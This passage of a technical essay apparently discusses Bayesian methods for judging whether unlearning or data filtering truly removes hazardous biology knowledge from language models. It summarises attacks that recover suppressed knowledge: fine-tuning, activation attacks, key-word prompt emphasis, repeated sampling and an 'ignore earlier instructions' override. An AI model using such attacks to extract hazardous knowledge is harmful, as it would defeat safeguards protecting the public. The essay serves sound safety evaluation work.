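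If a tester adds MCU to the twelve earlier methods, it counts as an unresolved case, not a success. The uniform formula then gives a prior probability of absence of 1/15 (7%) if the knowledge is still there after MCU and 2/15 (13%) if it is gone.

### Filtering the data before training

A model that was never trained on the target material is a different case from an unlearned one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and removed documents related to dangerous biology from the data for the others.

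Their strong filter used a list of terms drawn from about 24,000 papers on the subject. It discarded any document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version filtered the main set the same way, but for the final stage of training it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those that looked harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

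Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a second test in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred steps. This attack teaches the models the material directly, so even a full recovery would not have shown that they knew it beforehand.

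Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is more informative about what was in the weights, because it taught the models almost nothing about the subject. It still quickly undid circuit breaking, the approach behind RR, so the attack can expose suppressed knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, so the attack exposed no suppressed knowledge in them.

There were exceptions. An attack on the models' internal activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the model rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack led the models to use general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Filtered models also did worse than circuit-breaking models when the prompt included 16 solved examples.

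Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense or combination of defenses withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. Under the working definition, answers copied from an abstract are not evidence that the weights encode the knowledge, though they do matter for judging what the model can help people do.

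These experiments don't provide a base rate, because the filtered models came from one project and their resistance to attacks doesn't confirm that the knowledge is absent. The main reason for a high prior of absence is that the models had little opportunity to learn the material. How high the prior should be depends on the fact. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 documents mention a fact and the filter catches each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. There is a 39% chance that at least one gets through. A single mention may not be enough for the model to learn the fact, but a fact that also appears in ordinary textbooks will almost certainly survive the filter.

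### Starting again from fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The idea is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it cannot acquire the target knowledge if those outputs never contain it.

The students relearned the target material far more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher's performance on that material had been suppressed. An RMU teacher that still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems produced a student less resistant to relearning than a teacher trained by another method to answer only 1.3%.

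Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *αβ* × noise.

Here *α* sets how much of the old model to replace, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of *α* made the student more resistant but required more training to repair it. At the strongest settings, the student matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute.

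Those results come from very small models and attacks of 500 steps. For a realistic test on WMDP, the researchers used Gemma-2-2B with *α* = 0.25 and no noise, so they only shrank every weight by a quarter before the repair. Resistance improved, but general knowledge fell by nearly 5 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Such a model probably shouldn't get the same prior as one that started from random weights.

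Knowing only that a model was unlearned by distillation therefore does little to set the prior. *DUET* (2026) trains a student to imitate a teacher whose prompt contains instructions to withhold the target knowledge. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, adding an instruction to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's stayed low. But the student's prompt had no withholding instructions to ignore, so its score would probably have stayed low even if its weights still encoded the answers.

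Another approach confines the target knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, a model matched a retrained model once its Harry Potter component was turned off. This result is encouraging, but one case is too few for a base rate, and the prior depends on whether the knowledge stayed inside the component during training.

A tester who can't tell whether a method works more like filtering or more like ordinary unlearning can use a weighted average of the priors for the two. For example, if the prior probability of absence is 90% for filtering and 5% for ordinary unlearning, and there is a 30% chance that the method resembles filtering, the combined prior is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 30%.

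### The same failure from different starting points

The table applies two likelihood ratios to these three priors. The smaller one, 1.13, is the estimate for a failed round of prompt attacks on unlearned models.

| Prior | After *L* = 1.13 | After *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 34% |
| 30% | 33% | 81% |
| 90% | 91% | 98.9% |

An *L* of 10 is strong evidence of absence, but if the prior probability of absence was 5%, the model still probably has the knowledge. With a 90% prior, the chance that it has the knowledge falls to about 1%. Two auditors with different priors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

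In practice, *L* will usually also differ between the models. If a fact got past a filter, nobody trained the model to hide it, so ordinary questions have a reasonable chance of eliciting it. The same questions almost never work on an unlearned model. A failed prompt attack is therefore stronger evidence of absence for a filtered model than for an unlearned one. However, a fact the filtered model read only once or twice may be hard to recall for other reasons.

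### Which earlier cases are similar enough?

A new method belongs to many classes, and each gives a different base rate. MCU is an unlearning method, and the record of none in eight suggests 10%. It also changes internal representations, as four of the eight clearly do, and none in four gives 1/6, or 17%. If its developers argue that nothing like it has existed before, the record becomes none in zero and the formula gives 50%.

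This gets things backwards, because a developer could raise the prior just by describing the method as unusual. The narrower classes give higher numbers only because they contain fewer cases. A better approach is to start with the rate for the broad class and let results for the narrow class adjust it:

prior = (*m* × *r* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*).

Here *r* is the broad rate, *k* and *n* are the successes and cases in the narrow class, and *m* is the number of cases the broad rate should count for. With *r* = 10%, a method with no record of its own gets a prior of 10%. If *m* is 10 and attackers later recover the knowledge from four independent models treated with the method, the prior for the next one falls to 1/14, or 7%. Choosing *m* still requires judging how much the new method resembles the old ones, but a method no longer gets a higher prior just for being new.

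### Can an argument about how the method works raise the prior?

It can, and the high prior for filtered models depends on one. But most unlearning methods arrive with an explanation of why they should work, including those that attackers later broke. An explanation should raise the prior only so far as methods that work are more likely to have one like it. If 80% of the methods that remove knowledge come with a persuasive explanation, and so do 60% of those that don't, hearing one raises a 10% prior to just 13%. (Both percentages are invented.)

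The explanation must also be about removal. The theory behind MCU estimates how much of a change fine-tuning reverses after *T* steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−*cσ*²*T*),

where *σ*² is how much the internal states vary along a given direction and *c* is a constant. With an invented value of 0.1 for *cσ*², 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it takes 3,000 steps. Taken alone, this is a reason to expect the attack to be slow, which means a lower detection probability, *d*. It doesn't show that there is nothing left to recover.

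The researchers also argue that the minor directions carry details specific to each text, which fine-tuning on other texts can't reconstruct however long it runs. That would be closer to removal and could justify a somewhat higher prior. But the evidence so far is mostly that the attacks recovered little, which a lower *d* would explain equally well.

The argument for filtering is simpler because it concerns the model's training data, which an auditor with access can check without running an attack.

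### Do researchers mostly publish the failures?

If a paper that breaks a well-known method is easier to publish than one that tries and fails, the published record makes unlearning look less effective than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 methods remove the knowledge, and attacks always succeed against the other 80. If researchers publish 90% of their successful attacks and 30% of their failed ones, the literature will contain 72 methods that were broken and 6 that were not. Unlearning will appear to work about 8% of the time instead of 20%. Multiplying the odds of absence by 3, the ratio of the two publication rates, corrects for this.

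Selective reporting can also make new methods look stronger than they are, because developers choose which attacks to report and have little reason to include one that succeeds. TAR and RepNoise both looked strong in their original papers.

Experiments that test many methods against the same attacks suffer less from either problem. Che and colleagues reported TAR's resistance alongside the seven failures, and Qian and colleagues reported PALU's resistance on Llama. Such studies can still include only published methods, but there is little reason to think this would exclude the ones that work.

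If anything, developers are more likely to publish a method that looks successful, so a correction as large as 3 seems too generous for a prior based on these experiments.

### Using each result only once

Suppose a tester gives a new method a 10% prior probability of absence, and an attack with an *L* of 9 fails. The probability of absence is now 50%. If the tester then raises the prior to 50% because of the method's good record, and multiplies the odds by 9 again for the same failure, the probability rises to 90% without any new evidence.

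Double counting is harder to spot when the first result comes from someone else's paper. An auditor might raise the prior for an MCU model because the method resisted Deeb and Roger's attack, then run that attack on the same released model and count the failure in full, even though the run mostly repeats the published one. If the auditor tests a different model treated with MCU, the published result can inform the prior and the new failure can count as evidence. In that case, *d* should be the chance that this attack works on an MCU model that still has the knowledge. An estimate of *d* from older unlearning methods would be too high.

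Several papers can also cover the same case. At least four teams have attacked RMU, and their results make it very likely that the next RMU model still has the knowledge. For a method that works differently, their results together count as only one case.

Che and colleagues' experiment can supply both the prior and *d*, because the prior depends on how often unlearning leaves knowledge behind, while *d* measures how often an attack finds it. But errors in the data affect both. If fine-tuning taught some of those models the answers, fewer of them had kept the knowledge than it seems, so the prior probability of absence is too low. The attack also looks better at finding hidden knowledge than it is, so *L* is too high. These errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

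Developers who tune a method against an attack and later report its resistance to that attack can use the same result twice without noticing. The MCU researchers chose the number of dominant directions to ignore partly based on accuracy after the attack. This made little difference. On biology, they reported 26.4% with eight directions, although 32 would have given 24.2%, and on cybersecurity every setting they listed fell between 31.3% and 33.3%. When a paper doesn't list results for other settings, a tester should give its reported resistance less weight and rely more on attacks that weren't used in the tuning.

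## How much do repeated failures of the same attack add?

When a model samples its answers at random, an attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next, so testers often try many times before reporting a failure. How much more evidence a thousand failures provide than one depends on what the tester assumes about the chance that a single try succeeds.

### Three assumptions about the success rate

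Let *p* be the probability that one try succeeds if the knowledge is present, and suppose for now that there are no false recoveries. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a tester who knows *p*,

*L* = 1 / (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, *L* is about 23,000.

Testers rarely know *p*, so they have to average over the values they consider possible. If π(*p*) is the density they assign to those values,

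P(*n* failures | Present) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ π(*p*) d*p*.

A convenient choice is the Beta(*a*, 1) distribution, with density *a* × *p*^(*a* − 1). It is uniform when *a* = 1 and piles up near zero when *a* is small. The integral is then *a* × B(*a*, *n* + 1), where B is the Beta function, and this equals the product

1/(1 + *a*) × 2/(2 + *a*) × … × *n*/(*n* + *a*).

With *a* = 1, the product cancels to 1/(*n* + 1), so *L* is *n* + 1, or 1,001 after a thousand failures. With *a* = 0.2, the product after a thousand failures is 0.231, so *L* is only 4.3.

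| Assumption about *p* | *L*, 1 failure | *L*, 10 failures | *L*, 100 failures | *L*, 1,000 failures | 10% prior after 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 | 99.96% |
| Uniform | 2 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 99.1% |
| Beta(0.2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 33% |

The answers differ because, if the model has the knowledge, a thousand attempts are unlikely to all fail unless the attack's success rate is around one in a thousand or lower. The first tester has ruled out such a low rate, and the second gives it a probability of 0.1%. Under Beta(0.2, 1), the probability that *p* is below 0.001 is 0.001^0.2, or about 25%, so a thousand failures are not very surprising even if the model has the knowledge.

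Each further failure adds less evidence, and the returns diminish quickly. The *i*th failure multiplies the odds of absence by (*i* + *a*)/*i*. With *a* = 0.2, the first failure multiplies them by 1.2 and the thousandth by 1.0002, and doubling *L* takes about 32 times as many tries. For the tester who knows *p*, every failure counts the same, because that tester has nothing left to learn about the success rate.

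### Why evidence for zero builds slowly

Statisticians have the same difficulty when they test whether an effect is exactly zero. Johnson and Rossell showed in 2010 that the strength of the evidence depends on how much probability the alternative hypothesis assigns to effects close to zero, a result restated in *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025). If the true effect is zero and the alternative has a continuous density that is positive at zero, then under certain regularity conditions the Bayes factor for the alternative (a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible effects) shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−1/2). A hundred times as much data therefore strengthens the evidence for a zero effect only tenfold. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that this leaves many standard Bayesian methods only marginally better than classical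 significance tests at summarizing evidence for a null hypothesis.

The exponent differs for extraction attempts, where *L* grows roughly as *n*^*a*, but the reason is the same. More data quickly rules out large effects but leaves small ones, which are hard to distinguish from zero.

Johnson and Rossell's remedy was a prior whose density falls to zero at the null value. With the simplest version, the Bayes factor shrinks as *n*^(−3/2), so a hundred times as much data gives a thousand times as much evidence. A comparable prior for extraction is Beta(2, 1), with density 2*p*. *L* is then (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, or about 500,000 after a thousand failures. To use this prior, a tester would need a reason to think that very low success rates are rare among models that have the knowledge. Unlearning is a reason to think they are common, because it trains the model to make answers that reveal the knowledge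 improbable.

### When the attack cannot reach the knowledge

So far, every model with the knowledge has had some chance of revealing it. But a family of attacks may be unable to reach the knowledge at all, as when no prompt works and only a change to the weights brings the answer back. Let *w*, the blind-spot probability, be the chance of this if the knowledge is present, and let *m* be the probability of *n* failures if the attack can reach it. Then

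*L* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *m*).

More tries can push *m* toward zero, but they don't change *w*, so *L* can never exceed 1/*w*. For example, if *w* = 0.3, a thousand failures give an *L* of 3.3 whether *p* is known to be 0.01 or has a uniform prior, and 2.2 if *p* has a Beta(0.2, 1) prior. With *w* = 0, the first two values would be 23,000 and 1,001. At *w* = 0.3, a 10% prior probability that the model lacks the knowledge cannot rise above 27%, however many times the attack fails.

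Most of the possible gain comes early. With a uniform *p* and the same *w*, ten failures give an *L* of 2.75, and the next 990 raise it only to 3.3, so repeating the same attack is no substitute for trying a different one.

The ceiling on *L* may be very low for prompts. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best of the five input-space attacks failed on all seven models known to have the knowledge. If those failures reflect blind spots rather than bad luck, the earlier calculation gives *w* = 8/9 for the next such model. More tries with those attacks could then never raise *L* above 1.13.

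A thousand failures suggest that the attack's success rate is below about 0.3%, but a tester would see the same result if the model had the knowledge and the attack could not extract it.

### Programs that may have no faults

Engineers who assess safety-critical software also have to interpret long runs of tests in which nothing happens. Their terms correspond to those for extraction as follows.

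| Software | Language model |
|---|---|
| The program is fault-free | The knowledge is absent |
| The program has a fault | The knowledge is present |
| The program passes a test | An extraction attempt fails |
| The program fails a test | An extraction attempt succeeds |

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of passing *n* independent tests as

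P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance that a faulty program fails one test. Dividing the first term by the second gives the posterior odds that the program is fault-free, which are the prior odds multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the rule for a tester who knows *p*.

Estimating the probability of no faults, as well as the failure rate, is most clearly useful in a system with two safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex safeguard that fails on a random demand with probability *p*A and a simple one that has a fault with probability *p*B. They call the simple one "possibly perfect" because it may never fail, however long it runs. If both probabilities are known, the chance that both safeguards fail on a random demand is at most *p*A × *p*B. Multiplying two failure rates instead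 could understate that chance, because a demand that defeats one safeguard may also be harder than average for the other.

The same bound applies to a language model behind a filter. In a hypothetical example, if the filter misses 10% of requests for the target knowledge and there is a 50% chance that the model has it, a random request obtains it with probability at most 5%. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who looks for requests that the filter misses.

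These engineers also found that seemingly neutral assumptions about *p* can mislead. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a uniform distribution looks cautious because it gives a faulty program an average failure rate of one half, but that high rate makes confidence in the program grow fast once it starts passing tests.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, thought that treating each tenfold range of *p* as equally likely was closer to the usual reasoning about software, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The tester then has to choose a lowest possible value for *p*. For extraction, a thousand failures give an *L* of about 2.2 if that limit is one in a million, and 1.3 if it is one in a hundred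 trillion. Bertolino and Strigini point out that the limit is a very strong assumption because no later evidence can revise it. In one of their comparisons, a program with a 10% prior of being correct overtakes one with a 50% prior after a million passed tests, because the assessor assumed a higher limit for the first.

### What a worst-case assumption can support

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs about *p* instead of choosing a full distribution, then uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favorable conclusion.

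Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to the question of whether a program will keep passing tests. Suppose an assessor gives it a 50% chance of being fault-free, and it passes *n* tests. If *p* is high, those tests would have exposed the fault. If *p* is extremely low, the fault probably won't show up in the next *n* tests either. The worst case is in between. Writing *x* for (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of passing another *n* tests is

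(0.5 + 0.5*x*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*),

which is never below 0.83. They prove that spreading the probability over many values of *p* cannot give a lower result than the worst single value. For a language model with a 10% prior probability of absence, the same calculation gives at least a 48% chance that an attack that has failed a thousand times will fail another thousand times.

That is a prediction about the attack. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the same worst case to estimate the probability that there are no faults, because each conclusion has its own worst case. For the conclusion that the knowledge is absent, the worst case is a success rate so close to zero that a thousand failures would be nearly certain even if the model had the knowledge. *L* is then 1, and the tester has learned nothing about whether the knowledge is gone.

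Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, therefore add another belief, the probability that *p* is above zero but below some value *y*. In the worst case, all of those low rates are practically zero and the rest equal *y*. If a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model with the knowledge has a success rate below 0.01, a thousand failures give an *L* of at least

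1 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 3.3.

This is the blind-spot formula again. The tester only has to believe that the attack might succeed less than 1% of the time, not that it can never reach the knowledge in 30% of cases.

Zhao and colleagues consider such results too conservative to be of much practical use. They suggest that assessors reject any unreasonable distributions they have left open, but only before seeing the test results. An assessor may be able to argue that any fault in simple software would show up fairly often, but it is harder to argue this about knowledge left in an unlearned model.

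All of this assumes that the tries are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can change conservative estimates significantly. Fresh random samples from the same model and prompt are independent for a given *p*. Reworded prompts usually aren't, because if one wording fails, similar ones probably will too. In the extreme case of greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, a thousand runs of one prompt count as a single try because they all produce the same answer.

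### Sampling the same question 128 times

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what repeated sampling adds. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* sampled answers. When each answer simply counts as revealing or not, this is the probability that at least one of the *k* reveals the target. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the probability for smaller values of *k* from those. If *c* of the 200 reveal the target, the estimate is

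1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*.

The table gives their results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. An automatic classifier judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives *L* for 128 failures on a question, assuming that models with the knowledge leak it as often as the model in that row.

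| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers | *L* for 128 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target facts | 28.8% | 88.6% | 3.3 |
| Retrained without them | 16.9% | 62.2% | – |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% | 2.3 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 1.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | 0.8 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% | 0.9 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.4 |

A single success rate doesn't fit these results. If every question had a 4.9% chance of leaking per answer, as LoUK's average suggests, 128 answers would leak the target 99.8% of the time instead of 60.2%. Answers to some questions leak the target readily, while answers to others almost never do. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize each model's results with a curve in which the probability of no leak falls as *k*^(−γ). For five of the seven unlearning methods they list, γ is between 0.135 and 0.293. Under Beta(0.2, 1), the probability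 of no success falls approximately as *n*^(−0.2), so that assumption is consistent with how these models behave.

The paper concludes that sensitive information reliably resurfaces under sampling. The retrained model makes this less clear, because it leaked on 62.2% of questions without having seen the target facts. Its successes must be guesses, inferences from other material or scoring errors. With false recoveries this common, 128 failures are weak evidence in either direction. Without false recoveries, the NPO row would give an *L* of 3.9 instead of 1.5. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that a retrained model doesn't get right.

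An *L* below 1 means that the failures slightly favor the view that the model has the knowledge. RULE-GradDiff, the method the paper introduces, shows how this can happen. During unlearning, it repeatedly samples answers, picks out the revealing ones and trains the model against them. The resulting model gives the right answer far less often than one that never learned the facts, so it seems to have learned to avoid right answers, including lucky guesses. It could avoid them whether or not its weights still encode the facts.

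Sampling settings can also rule out the right answer, however many samples are drawn. Top-p limits each choice to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability, so the right answer can't appear if its first token falls outside that group. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random.

On the WMDP biology questions, an NPO version of Zephyr-7B stayed at 26% accuracy no matter how many answers researchers sampled. It wrote gibberish when asked for free-form answers, and chose "I don't know" more than 90% of the time when given that option. But Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge from another NPO version of the same model by fine-tuning it on retained material. If the two versions are similar, repeated sampling missed knowledge that a different attack could reach.

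### Changing the prompt instead of trying again

A different attack can change the prompt instead of tampering with the model. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that unlearned models often stop responding to the key words in a question. They changed the prompt to emphasize the words that mattered most to the original model's correct answer. They used greedy decoding and compared the results with repeated sampling without this emphasis. The table shows the share of supposedly forgotten answers that each approach recovered, averaged over six unlearning methods.

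| Questions | Repeated sampling | Key words emphasized, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as roughly twofold, although the ratios range from 1.5 to 2. Sampling had not found the additional answers, but emphasis made them the model's first choice.

The researchers tested different selections of key words for each question, so the changed prompt also had several chances and the comparison isn't quite one try against many. On four-option questions, some of the answers it recovered may be lucky guesses, which makes the news and Harry Potter results more convincing than those on biology. The method also requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

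If all the forgotten answers about news articles were still in the weights, and none of the recoveries were false, a failure of repeated sampling would have an *L* of 1.5 and a failure of the changed prompt an *L* of 2.0. The second failure is stronger evidence but still weak. Since both attacks work through the prompt, they may miss the same answers.

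## How should results from different attacks be combined?

The simplest way to combine the failures of different attacks is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose three attacks each have a detection probability of 0.8 and never produce false recoveries. Each failure has an *L* of 5, so the three together have an *L* of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises a 10% prior probability of absence to 93%.

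Multiplying is correct only if the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the knowledge, learning the result of one attack doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Across a mixed group of models, the attacks will still tend to fail together because they all fail on the models that lack the knowledge, but multiplying already accounts for this. Multiplying is incorrect if, among the models that have the knowledge, those that withstand one attack are also more likely to withstand the others.

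### When one cause defeats several attacks

Keep the three attacks, but suppose that a model with the knowledge suppresses it shallowly with probability 0.8 and deeply with probability 0.2. Each attack recovers shallowly suppressed knowledge 95% of the time and deeply suppressed knowledge 20% of the time. The detection probability of each attack is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8. But the probability that all three fail is

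0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1025,

so *L* is about 9.8 instead of 125, and the 10% prior rises to 52% instead of 93%. Almost all of the 0.1025 comes from deep suppression. Three failures practically rule out shallow suppression, but they would be common if the suppression were deep.

The same calculation works for any number of attacks and any number of ways to suppress knowledge. Writing *h* for one way and *dᵢₕ* for the probability that attack *i* succeeds against it,

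P(all fail | Present) = Σₕ P(*h* | Present) × (1 − *d*₁ₕ) × … × (1 − *dₙₕ*).

If there are no false recoveries, *L* is 1 divided by this sum. The attacks now need to be independent only for a given *h*, which is a much weaker assumption. The blind-spot formula is the special case in which one of the ways defeats every attack.

Veterinary scientists have a similar problem when they try to show that a region is free of an animal disease, because different kinds of inspection may miss the same infected herds. The scenario-tree method, which Martin and colleagues published in 2007, divides the animals into branches, such as high-risk and low-risk herds, and calculates the chance of detection along each branch.

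False recoveries can also have a common cause. If the test questions are easy to guess, several attacks may appear to succeed on a model that lacks the knowledge. Suppose *f* is 0.2 for each of three attacks. The chance that all three fail on such a model is 0.51 if the false recoveries are independent and 0.8 if they always coincide. This kind of dependence raises *L*, but here only by a factor of about 1.6. In the previous example, dependence between attacks on models with the knowledge lowered *L* by a factor of nearly 13.

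### What does the next attack add?

Testers usually run attacks one after another, so it helps to split the joint probability with the chain rule. If *F*₁ is the failure of the first attack, and so on, then

P(*F*₁, *F*₂, *F*₃ | Present) = P(*F*₁ | Present) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁, Present) × P(*F*₃ | *F*₁, *F*₂, Present).

The relevant detection probability for the third attack is its chance of success on models that have the knowledge and have withstood the first two. The table applies this to the example with shallow and deep suppression.

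| Failed attack | Chance of success given the earlier failures | Factor it adds | *L* so far | Probability of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 36% |
| Second | 0.35 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 46% |
| Third | 0.21 | 1.3 | 9.8 | 52% |

After the first failure, the probability that any suppression is deep rises from 20% to 80%, and after the second it rises to 98%. Each further attack of this kind then has little more than a 20% chance of finding the knowledge if the model has it.

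A weaker attack can therefore be the better choice for the fourth attempt. Suppose an attack works on 50% of shallow cases and 70% of deep ones. Its overall detection probability is 0.54, but its failure would multiply *L* by 3.3 and raise the probability of absence to 78%. If another attack had an overall detection probability of 0.8 but shared the earlier attacks' weakness against deep suppression, its failure would multiply *L* by only 1.25.

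Dependence between attacks can make two failures stronger evidence than the product of their separate *L* values indicates. If two forms of suppression are equally common, one attack might succeed 90% of the time against the first form and 10% against the second, while another attack does the reverse. Each has a detection probability of 0.5, so multiplying would give an *L* of 4. The actual value is about 11, because each attack usually succeeds where the other fails.

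A tester who knows nothing about how the attacks overlap can put a lower limit on *L*. The probability that every attack fails can't be greater than the probability that the strongest one fails, so if there are no false recoveries, the combined *L* is at least that of the strongest attack. For three attacks that each have a detection probability of 0.8, *L* is at least 5. Claiming a higher value requires an argument that the attacks fail for different reasons.

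### The search for Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon designed to emit sound underwater. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Two sonar searches of the ocean floor, in August 2009 and in spring 2010, also failed.

The French accident investigators then asked a group of search analysts to combine all the evidence. The analysts started with a prior probability for each location and multiplied it by the probability that each search would have missed a wreck there, as Stone, Keller and colleagues describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

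In the beacon search, the analysts estimated that the sensors would detect a working beacon with probability 0.9 and that a beacon would survive a crash with probability 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that the crash would destroy both or neither, it was 0.72. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first, for a combined probability of 0.77. Detecting no signal therefore reduced the weight of every location the ships had covered to 23% of its earlier value, compared with 8% under full independence.

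The ships had passed over the wreck. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it gave no signal, so both had probably failed in the crash. The analysts doubted the beacons enough to produce a second map, which assumed that neither had worked. The actual site had a high probability on that map. The 2011 search found the wreck within a week.

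Stone and colleagues later concluded that a joint distribution over beacon failure and location would have been better than two separate maps. An example with partly invented numbers shows why. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the wreck lay in the area the ships covered, and that the beacons had either both survived (80%) or both failed (20%). After the silence, the chance that the wreck is in that area falls to 30%. The chance that the beacons failed rises from 20% to 35%, or to 71% if the wreck is there. A second month of listening would have a 26% chance of finding a wreck in that area, even with fresh batteries, and hearing nothing again would have an *L* of 1.35 for the wreck being elsewhere. Sonar doesn't need the beacons, so with the analysts' estimated detection probability of 0.9, a failed sonar search would have an *L* of 10.

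The two-year delay was only partly due to searchers trusting the beacons' silence too much. The August 2009 search did go to an area that the ships had not covered, but the main search area in 2010 came from an analysis of how bodies and debris had drifted, and it was in the wrong place. Stone and colleagues think that failing to plan the 2010 search with Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) points out that Bayesian methods would not have helped if the analysts had treated the covered area as ruled out. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014), the lead analyst agrees that the method needs careful use, and adds that the joint distribution would also have given a probability that the beacons had failed.

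The analysts were more cautious about the first search of all, in which aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. They initially treated each leg of each flight as an independent chance to spot something and multiplied the probabilities of missing it. That made six days without a find look so unlikely that they suspected a problem they didn't know about. They therefore assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for most of that time. If *q* is the probability that an effective search would miss the debris from a given location, the probability of finding nothing becomes

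0.7 + 0.3 × *q*.

This is the blind-spot formula with *w* = 0.7, a subjective estimate, so the failed flights over a location could not have a combined *L* above 1.43, however many there were. Testers can treat a set of attacks the same way if its results look implausibly good.

### How much do real attacks overlap?

The best evidence on how closely the results of different attacks are related comes from Che and colleagues, who ran eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models. For each model and attack, they recorded how much the attack raised accuracy on the biology questions. They then applied principal component analysis, a method for finding a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have accounted for only about 27%.

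This doesn't mean that eleven attacks count as three independent ones, because the analysis concerns gains in accuracy, not whether an attack passes a threshold. Che and colleagues describe centering the gains but don't mention putting them on a common scale, so the fine-tuning attacks, which produced by far the largest gains, probably dominate the result. The first pattern mainly separates two types of fine-tuning on biology texts from all the other attacks.

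The correlations between pairs of attacks are more useful here. Input-space attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, while tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with input-space attacks. Part of the correlation may be an artifact, because most of the 65 models were snapshots from partway through unlearning, and an early snapshot that still answers most questions leaves little for any attack to recover.

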